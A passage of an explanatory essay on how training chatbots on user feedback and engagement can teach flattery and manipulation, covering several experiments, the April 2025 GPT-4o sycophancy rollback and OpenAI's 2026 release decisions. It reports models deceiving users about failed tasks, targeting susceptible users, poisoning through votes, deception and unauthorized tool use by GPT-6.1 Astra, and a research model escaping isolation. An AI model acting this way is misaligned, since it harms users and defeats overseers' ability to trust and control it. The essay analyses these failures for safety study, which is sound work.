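In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on signs of engagement at Chai Research, another company that offers social chatbots. The chatbot used the reward model to discard low-scoring replies. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this increased average conversation length by up to 70% and user retention by more than 30%.

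If the gains from Meta's eight A/B tests multiplied, breadth would have risen by 21% and depth by 74%. Not all of this came from retraining. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, and version 10 let characters send images unprompted. Nie and colleagues credit these features with much of the gain in breadth from both versions. The seven-day tests were also too short to show whether the improvements would last after the novelty wore off.

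There is a reasonable case for using engagement here, because people use these characters mainly for entertainment, which has no correct answers to check, and can leave whenever they are bored. Meta also took most of the reward from annotators' judgments and used engagement only to judge whether a finished version was better than the last. Choosing among a few finished versions gives a model far less opportunity to exploit the measure than thousands of updates that reward engagement directly.

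However, Meta also told the annotators to choose the more engaging reply, so the engagement target influenced the reward too. A reply can be engaging because it is funny or kind, or because it flatters, provokes or makes the user feel guilty about leaving. Engagement metrics count all of these as successes. Well-being is one of the product's stated purposes, but Nie and colleagues report no measure of it, and a week is too short to show whether someone has started to depend on a character or neglect their friends.

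Some improvements would be welcome under almost any definition of quality. For example, violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Nie and colleagues attribute this drop to annotators who labeled violations and rewrote the replies, so it came from targeting that behavior specifically. Most of the drop happened before launch.

Retraining the reward model can't show whether its labels reflect what people actually want. Gao and colleagues distinguish that problem from the gap between a reward model and its labels, which new comparisons every month narrow. If annotators and A/B tests both favor replies that keep people talking, a more accurate reward model will only make the policy better at keeping them talking. To detect a mismatch between the labels and what people want, Meta would need evidence other than annotator ratings and A/B tests, such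 as a survey asking users weeks later whether they were glad they had spent the time.

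## Experiments on what user ratings and choices teach a model

Meta kept most user reactions out of reinforcement learning, partly because those reactions favored flattery and pleasantries. Researchers can't tell exactly what such a bias would teach a model from a live product, because nobody knows what each user wanted. In a controlled experiment, they decide in advance what users will reward, so they can compare the model's new behavior with the feedback that produced it.

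### Training on ratings from susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

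In every round, the current model held new conversations. The top-rated sixteenth of these counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The model then trained on both groups with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which needs only a good or bad label for each reply rather than ranked pairs of replies.

| Setting | What users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
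| Talking about a personal problem, such as gambling | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that always failed | Not hearing about the failure | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Deciding whether to try something risky | Conversations after which they took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

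The model had gone through safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere, but the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same way. Stale data can't be the cause, because every round used conversations with the current model. On-policy data ensure that an update raises the reward, so they don't prevent harmful behavior when harmful replies earn higher rewards.

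### Targeting 2% of users

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behavior. This is plausible for the failed booking, because no user could see the error message, but less so for personal problems, where many people would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore changed that setting so that most users rewarded good advice and a minority, in one run only 2%, rewarded encouragement. The model saw a short profile of each user, like the notes a chatbot with memory might keep. The minority's profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot.

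The model learned to encourage the 2% and to advise everyone else properly. A simple calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. If the model can't tell users apart, encouraging everyone changes the average rating by

0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.88,

so training discourages it. If the model can tell them apart, encouraging only the 2% raises the average by 0.06. An A/B test based on ratings would show a tiny improvement, with no group of unhappy users to investigate.

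The model learned to target susceptible users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In another version, the profiles differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the susceptible users even faster. When both groups began with identical messages and the model had to tell them apart from the conversation, it made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. A developer therefore can't solve the problem just by deleting sensitive traits from the profiles.

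The way the experiment chose its training examples may have strengthened the effect. Only 6.25% of conversations counted as thumbs-up. If these were selected from all the conversations together and the susceptible users gave the highest ratings, 2% of users could have supplied nearly a third of the positive examples. Real products could have a similar imbalance, since few people rate replies and those who do may not be typical.

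### Filters and tests that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to stop the model from encouraging harmful urges, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. The versions they tried used a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, or the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. For personal problems and politics, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

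In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to make users doubt their plans instead, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination. This let the model avoid a bad score without doing the task, as Composer did with its clarifying questions. The filter missed this tactic even though it was given the tool's error and told to treat hiding the error as deception.

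Standard tests were no better at detecting the problem. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but left the harmful behavior mostly unchanged, so a developer who relied on these tests would have thought the fix had worked.

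A better test would use conversations and profiles like those in training, because they contain the cues that trigger the behavior. Usually only the developer has such data. Language models could recognize open encouragement of harm in these conversations but often missed subtle steering. The model's written reasoning was also misleading, since it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

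The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen in a real product. Real booking tools usually work, and people don't reliably enjoy the bad decisions that a chatbot encourages. The models were also small by current standards. Williams and colleagues point to concurrent work by Wen and colleagues with real people, in which training on annotators' feedback led models to mislead the annotators about whether answers were correct. Paid annotators are probably harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

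### Learning from the outputs that people keep

Users can influence a model's training without rating its answers. If they publish the answers they like and discard the rest, the model's answers that end up in a later model's web training data are mostly ones users liked. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) say in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that this has already happened, since GPT-3.5 was trained on web data that included text people had generated with GPT-3 and chosen to share.

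They simulated the process with Qwen3 4B on three kinds of planning puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks, coordinating Mars rovers, and Sokoban, the box-pushing game. In each generation, the model attempted 1,000 puzzles of one kind, and a program discarded the plans that didn't work. The next generation trained on the successful attempts from all generations so far. If several attempts solved the same puzzle, only the one with the shortest plan stayed in the data.

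After five generations, the model solved about three times as many block and Sokoban puzzles as at the start, and five times as many rover puzzles. The table gives the average number of block puzzles solved out of 1,000, with and without the selection.

| Generation | Trained on selected attempts | Trained on all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52 | 52 |
| 1 | 110 | 71 |
| 2 | 132 | 82 |
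| 3 | 149 | 84 |
| 4 | 142 | 84 |
| 5 | 154 | 79 |

Selection accounts for most of the gain, even though it left the fifth generation only 356 attempts to train on, compared with 4,017 without selection. The model also learned to find longer plans. For the block puzzles, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35.

However, the experiment used the same puzzles for training and testing. The model tries every puzzle again in each generation, so it sometimes solves one by luck and can then memorize the solution. Part of the gain may therefore not carry over to new puzzles.

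### Selection as an unstated reward

Corrêa and colleagues proved that training on selected outputs is a form of reinforcement learning. Suppose the model makes N attempts and N₊ of them survive. If survivors have a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the policy gradient estimate is

(1/N) Σ ∇log π(y|x),

where the sum covers only the survivors, because a reward of 0 removes every other term. Training the model to imitate the survivors uses the same sum divided by N₊ instead of N. The two updates point in the same direction and differ only in size. If 52 of 1,000 attempts survive, the policy gradient is 0.052 times the imitation gradient.

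This exact match holds only for attempts from the current model. Corrêa and colleagues extend the result to earlier models' attempts by adding a weighted term. Imitation doesn't correct for attempts coming from an older model, so an answer that the old model wrote 10% of the time and the current one writes 1% of the time has ten times the influence it would have in on-policy training.

In real use, the unstated reward is the chance that someone keeps or shares an answer. Suppose people share 30% of flattering answers and 10% of plain ones, and the model writes equal numbers of each. Then 75% of the shared answers are flattering. Even though no developer chose to reward flattery, a new model that imitates the shared answers flatters 75% of the time. If each later model imitates the shared answers of the one before it, the rate rises to 90% and then 96%.

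Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a reward is hard to understand or control. It could conflict with the model's safety training, and any bias in people's choices could build up over the generations. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the program selected only plans that worked. The experiment with simulated users by Williams and colleagues does show the effect a biased judge can have. An unstated reward is also harder to inspect than a log of ratings. A developer with a log can compare liked and disliked answers, whereas the web contains only the answers people chose to publish.

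### Planting content through votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who votes dishonestly from an ordinary user account. The attacker could write prompts and vote on the replies, but couldn't edit the replies or the training data. The developer then trained one shared model on everyone's votes, so whatever the attacker planted would reach all users.

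Most experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 training examples, of which 200 came from the attacker. The researchers tested the model by having it choose between a true statement and the planted one. Before training, it chose a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time, and afterward up to 65%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. In 53% of cases, the model also chose code that skipped a security check on web connections. Scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

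Planted content shows up easily when a model chooses between two statements, and a model that guessed would choose the false one half the time. When asked open questions, the model almost always answered from its original knowledge about the animal and the news, even after training on 2,000 malicious examples out of 5,000. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, it repeated planted content in 16% of answers. Insecure code was much easier to plant and appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 malicious examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it believe something new.

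The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. When about 100 malicious examples about financial news were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. The attacker's votes all favor the same kind of answer on one subject, while the ordinary votes are mostly about other subjects and so don't cancel them. If this holds at larger scales, having more users won't protect a product. But Meta's training set of heart reactions contained a million examples, a hundred times as many as the largest set in these experiments, and no result shows that 100 votes would still matter at that size.

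Another training method, direct preference optimization, was less vulnerable. With it, the rate of choosing false statements rose by about 11%, and planted content appeared in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless call the effects comparable.

They tested no defenses, but call for audits of user feedback, cleaner data and training methods that resist manipulation. *TPO* (2026) tests one such method, using training losses designed to tolerate bad labels on data where the preferred and rejected answers are swapped in 10% to 40% of pairs. This differs from the attack on votes, in which the attacker also writes the prompts. The test also measures average accuracy, which could be high even if the model repeats one planted falsehood.

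Since the number of malicious votes seems to matter most, a developer could limit how many training examples any one account supplies and look for bursts of votes on an unusual subject. An attacker with many accounts could get around the limit, so the developer should also ask each new version of the model open-ended questions about any subject with such a burst.

### When retraining settles down

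In all these loops, the deployed model affects the data that will train its successor. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. In *Performative Prediction*, they worked out the conditions under which repeated retraining eventually stops changing the model.

Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that arise while a model with parameters θ is in use, and let ℓ be the training loss. Retraining chooses

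θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. Changing the parameters by one unit shifts the data distribution by at most ε, measured by how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The number γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and a large γ keeps the best parameters from moving far when the data change. The number β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this factor is below 1.

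For a one-dimensional example, take a website that predicts how long people will watch a video, a case that Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, also uses. Suppose people would watch for 2 minutes on the video's merits alone. The site promotes videos with high predictions, so each predicted minute adds ε minutes of watching. Retraining with squared error then sets

new prediction = 2 + ε × old prediction.

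For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The table starts from a prediction of zero.

| Round of retraining | Prediction if ε = 0.5 | Prediction if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 14.9 |
| Eventually | 4.0 | Grows without limit |

When people's response to a prediction pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, retraining can make the predictions swing back and forth. Suppose a navigation app predicts the delay on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high, so the real delay is 22 minutes minus 1.2 times the prediction. A prediction of 10 minutes would be correct. But if the app starts at 11, retraining gives 8.8, then 11.4, then 8.3, and the swings keep growing.

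Even when retraining settles, the stable model may not have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same numbers can describe a person's choice. Suppose someone chooses option A 60% of the time when the model predicts 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the real chance by 0.3 points. Retraining settles at a prediction of 64.3%, which matches the real chance. Yet a prediction of 75% has a lower squared error, even though it raises the real chance to only 67.5%. The person's choice becomes more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccurate prediction adds.

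Ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for this advantage, because it treats the latest data as fixed. Reinforcement learning on user ratings can, because the policy gradient reinforces any action that leads to a higher rating, including one that changes what the user does. In the experiment with risky decisions, the chatbot earned higher ratings by making users more likely to take the risk.

### Which assumptions fail for language models

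The theorem requires a loss that is strongly convex in the parameters, meaning it curves upward everywhere, like a bowl. A language model's loss does not have this shape. Perdomo and colleagues proved that without strong convexity, retraining can fail to settle for any ε above zero. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids this problem by describing how the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. The theorem also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss, but developers stop after a limited number of updates. Perdomo and colleagues' version for single gradient steps still requires strong convexity and places a stricter limit on ε.

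It is doubtful that the limit on ε holds when a reward model trains a policy. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy, and so change the data for the next reward model. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and a new reward model changes the difference between their scores from +0.02 to −0.02. A policy that only maximizes the score switches completely from one answer to the other. With a KL penalty of 0.01, the first answer's share falls from 88% to 12%, and with a penalty of 0.1, it falls only from 55% to 45%. A stronger penalty therefore makes the loop more likely to settle, but the policy improves less in each round.

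Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data. This is rarely true for a chatbot, because users learn, products change and new people arrive. Hardt shows that if the model's effect on the data stays weak enough, the starting model's influence still fades with repeated retraining when conditions change, but retraining may never settle on one model.

### Ways to make retraining settle

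Developers can make retraining more stable by slowing it down. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes penalties that prevent large jumps between rounds. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining settle in a broader class of problems. In the navigation example, training on equal amounts of data from the last two rounds makes the prediction settle at 10 minutes. The predictions of the video site with ε = 1.2 still don't settle, because they keep moving in one direction and the older data only slows them.

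Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, which works even when the response is strong. With a penalty of 0.5, the video site's new prediction is (2 + 1.2 × old prediction) / 1.5, which settles at 6.7 minutes. That is too low, since people watch for 10 minutes, but the predictions can still rank videos correctly. For example, a video that people would watch for 1 minute on its merits settles lower, at 3.3 minutes.

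This ranking is reliable only if promotion affects all videos equally. Suppose promotion has a strong effect on the 1-minute video (ε = 1.2) and a weaker one on the 2-minute video (ε = 0.5). The worse video still settles at 3.3, but the better one now settles at 2.0. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, which matter for chatbots because some kinds of answer, such as flattery, may influence people's reactions more than others.

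Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train on a mixture of human and model-written text. If every round uses 10% fresh human text and 90% text from the latest model, the model's difference from the human text shrinks by 10% per round, and after 22 rounds only a tenth of it remains. If the developer also keeps all the old model-written text, reducing the difference to a tenth would take on the order of ten billion rounds.

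These results assume that the model-written text is a random sample of the model's output. If users choose which answers to keep, retraining can settle on a quite different model. Suppose 10% of the human text is flattering, and users are three times as likely to keep a flattering answer as a plain one. With the same mixture of 10% human text and 90% kept answers, retraining settles on a model that flatters 87% of the time.

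## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: a release that passed its tests

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, models learned to flatter and mislead because the experimenters had chosen what the simulated users would reward. OpenAI accidentally produced a flattering model with feedback from real users when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and tested the update, and why it went ahead with the release.

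The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored the release for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation.

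This was a periodic update, trained only partly on user ratings. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so it had far more time to test each one than Cursor has in its cycle of a few hours.

### A new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

OpenAI trains an update in two stages. The model first imitates good replies written by people or other models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, and several reward signals score them. The criteria include whether a reply is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

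The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal measures or how much weight each signal had.

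The following example uses invented numbers to show how two changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. A user shows the model a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model can give a frank reply or a flattering one.

| Reward signal | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A second new signal | 0.5 | 0.7 |

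Suppose training adds up the signals with equal weights and includes a KL penalty of 0.1, and the two replies start out equally likely. The next table shows how far ahead the frank reply is in total score and how often the trained model flatters.

| Signals in use | Lead of the frank reply | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | +0.3 | 5% |
| Primary and thumbs | +0.1 | 27% |
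| Primary and second new signal | +0.1 | 27% |
| All three | −0.1 | 73% |

The primary signal favors the frank reply by 0.3 in every row, but its share of the total weight falls from 100% to a third. The model still usually gives the frank reply when either new signal is added alone, but it usually flatters when both are added. A developer who tested the two changes separately and checked only for general quality could approve both. Counting flattering replies would have revealed the problem after the first change, when their rate rose from 5% to 27%.

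OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes one change at a time, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. OpenAI also says that memory made the problem worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about training methods, infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down from single replies, much as Meta did with hearts, and that this reward model was too easy to over-optimize. He also says that reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. "Always" is too strong, because the policy gradient follows the weighted total. But flattery is probably one of the first ways training finds to raise that total, because a compliment takes only a few words, while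 being right more often may require abilities the model lacks.

Lambert also quotes John Schulman, who co-wrote Gao and colleagues' study of over-optimization. Schulman thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Someone who shares their business plan wants to hear that it's good, while a stranger rating the same reply has no stake in the plan. Thumbs data always come from the person who wrote the prompt. Paid annotators who judge other people's conversations, as in Meta's static chats, avoid this particular bias.

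It is unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed never to have trained on the data this way before, since it had collected it for years. He bases this on OpenAI's longer explanation, which calls the reward "additional". But the first explanation describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models. Perhaps OpenAI had used the data before in some other way, and the April update was the first to turn it into a separate reward.

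### What each test found

Before a release, OpenAI ran the checks listed below. The last row is a check it didn't have.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in use | Some testers said it felt "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
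| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Telling users what they want to hear | None in the release process |

OpenAI also checks for severe risks, such as help with bioweapons, and has people attack the model to find weaknesses, but only for frontier models and risky new products. These checks are designed to find a different kind of fault anyway.

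The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. They had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none explicitly flagged it in this version, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

A sycophancy test might not have stopped the release even if OpenAI had run one. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned users who set out to do harm. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to decide whether to launch. It could easily have treated a sycophancy score the same way.

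### Why the A/B test approved the fault

An A/B test can reveal a fault only if the fault lowers something the test measures. OpenAI's test measured user approval, and the fault was a tendency to give responses that win approval, so it was unlikely to lower the test's results.

Consider another invented example. In 10% of conversations, users ask for an opinion on their own plans or work. The old version gets approval in 70% of these and the flattering version in 85%. In all other conversations, both get 80%. Overall approval is then

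old version: 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 80 = 79.0%,

new version: 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 80 = 80.5%.

The new version wins by 1.5 points, entirely because of flattery. A test with more users would measure that margin more precisely but would not reveal the problem.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also part of the reward, so they gave little independent evidence of quality. Side-by-side preferences and usage patterns are different measurements, but they can share the same bias, because a user who enjoys flattery will probably prefer the flattering reply and keep chatting.

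OpenAI also says in its first explanation that it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't account for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. A person who hears that quitting their job is a brave decision may give a thumbs-up immediately and regret the decision a month later, but the rating won't reflect that regret. Praise that is pleasant at first can also become irritating with repetition.

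The fault may have become obvious within two days of the full release because many more people were using the model than in the test. If one user in 10,000 is annoyed enough to complain publicly, a test on 100,000 people produces ten scattered complaints, while a release to 500 million produces 50,000, enough for people to compare examples and recognize a pattern. An average approval score includes the same annoyed users, but they are too small a share to change it much.

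Lambert suggests that the new version may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B result was correct for most conversations, and the mistake was to average over all of them. Separate results for each kind of conversation would have helped OpenAI see where the approval came from, but someone would still have had to read the replies to tell good advice from flattery. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had been a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus.

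### Was the launch decision reasonable?

The test numbers were favorable, but a few testers felt uneasy about the update. OpenAI launched it because users in the A/B test had responded well, and now calls that decision "the wrong call."

Willison had criticized OpenAI's first explanation as "relatively thin". In it, the company blamed short-term feedback but didn't mention the tests or the testers' doubts. He welcomed the second explanation, and thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had used the model.

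Lambert is more sympathetic to the decision. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements to check, and points out that researchers spend their careers improving scores. Models that feel odd are also common, and it can be hard to say what is wrong with them. If every vague complaint stopped a release, OpenAI would release very little. He criticizes the company for making its training more complicated faster than it expanded its tests, and for training on user data without enough controls.

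The testers deserved more weight than their small number suggests, though. Their judgment didn't depend on what ordinary users enjoyed, so it was one of the few sources of evidence that the new reward couldn't have inflated. Ten approval measures that share a bias provide little more evidence than one. There was also little reason to hurry. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so users would have lost little from a delay of a week or two, and the testers would have had time to work out what bothered them.

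Lambert rejects the suspicion, held by some respected people in AI, that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose and retreated only because of the backlash. He says that people who train model behavior at the leading companies aren't trying to increase engagement and have more immediate problems. OpenAI's account is also consistent with an accident, since OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that the model should not be sycophantic. But rewarding a model for approval favors flattery whether or not anyone intends it.

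### What carries over to faster loops

Fresh data would not have prevented the episode, because the problem was the reward. GPT-4o trained on its own replies, which were close to on-policy. Fresh data also didn't protect the models in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

A fast retraining loop would make the same fault harder to undo. OpenAI had only one bad version and knew which version to restore, but it watched the new one for two days before it knew what was wrong. In two days, Composer's cycle could produce nine or ten checkpoints, and Tab's between 24 and 32. If such a loop rewarded flattery, restoring the previous checkpoint would undo only the latest update. The developer would have to find out when the flattery began, return to a checkpoint from before then, and decide what to do with the user reactions collected since.

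A developer can apply a temporary fix however quickly it retrains its models. OpenAI changed the system prompt, which took effect without new training and gave the company time to roll back the update. In a live training loop, the developer would also have to pause training, or the reward would keep reinforcing the behavior that the new prompt was meant to suppress.

### The promised changes

In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, train the model away from sycophancy, and let more users test updates before release. It also promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality. That control might help people who dislike flattery, but others may use it to choose a more flattering assistant. Personal settings also make testing harder. Lambert notes that a developer would need test users who cover the whole range of normal use, which is almost impossible.

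The second explanation was more specific about releases. OpenAI said that it would:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looks good;
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
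- sometimes let volunteers try a version in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- better evaluate whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most, because the others mainly produce evidence, and OpenAI had already ignored some evidence in April.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests because of the model's behavior, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which carries a Reuters story. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

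GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed from its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026). It did poorly on tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people would want. It also had a problem with "scope authorization": it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI also saw what it considered high levels of deception.

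This is a change from 2025, when OpenAI mostly used its deception tests to track progress and didn't block launches over them. The decision also hurt OpenAI, since it came the day before the company's annual developer conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

But GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier case than the GPT-4o update, because its alignment scores were bad enough to be a reason against release. In 2025 OpenAI had promised to block a launch on qualitative evidence even when the measurements looked good, and the shelving doesn't show whether it would do that. OpenAI was also under far more pressure by then. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization. We can't tell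 how much of the decision came from the lessons of GPT-4o and how much from these incidents.

A comparison with the previous version is also of little use if that version was unsafe. Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by using fake identities to deceive developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it described as real.

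### The release process in November 2026

OpenAI described its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 2026. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarizes the three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it enters the next stage, and OpenAI can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

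Before employees can use a model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests look for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions. Others replay records of work in Codex to measure the new model's general tendencies. Employees then use the model for real work, and OpenAI considers the model's behavior when deciding whether to release it publicly. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety tests and reviews the warnings from monitoring during internal use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

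Several of these steps would have helped in April 2025. OpenAI now runs alignment tests before a model reaches any user, and it counts employees' experience as evidence. Replaying old conversations is especially relevant because it shows how a new version behaves in realistic situations without asking users whether they liked it. OpenAI calls its method for this Deployment Simulation. AI Brief (2026) reports that OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed, and that its predictions of behavior after launch had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurred in 30 of every 100,000 replies, a prediction with that error would be 20 or 45, which is accurate enough to notice if a fault had become ten times as common. Someone still has to decide which faults to count, and nobody was counting flattery in the April release process.

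Employees may also be poor judges of sycophancy. Lambert argued in 2025 that many people at leading AI companies don't notice such problems because they use carefully written prompts or special versions of the models. An engineer who asks Codex to fix a program rarely sees how the same model responds to someone who is lonely or angry.

The new process mainly addresses security breaches by models rather than flattery. OpenAI tightened it after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Such breaches leave clear traces. In September, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training had sent questions to an outside chatbot. Flattery is harder to detect because each reply can look like ordinary kindness.

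Other documents are more relevant to the problem of April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists harmful manipulation among the risks the company assesses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In a loop like Cursor's, where training can't continue until users have tried the latest checkpoint, such a rule would also affect how quickly the developer could release new versions.

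OpenAI seems to have kept its promise to explain smaller updates at least once. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, it published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. In 2025 it had published such reports only for big launches. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the new card in detail.

Jasper Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but objects that a private company made the decision alone. OpenAI loses money and customers when it delays a model, and its competitors may not delay theirs. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. An outside assessor would have less reason to trust a favorable A/B test. But if it had relied on the same evaluations as OpenAI in 2025, it would have missed the sycophancy too. It would have needed its own sycophancy test, or access to the testers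 who thought the model felt slightly off.

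## Testing checkpoints that ship every few hours

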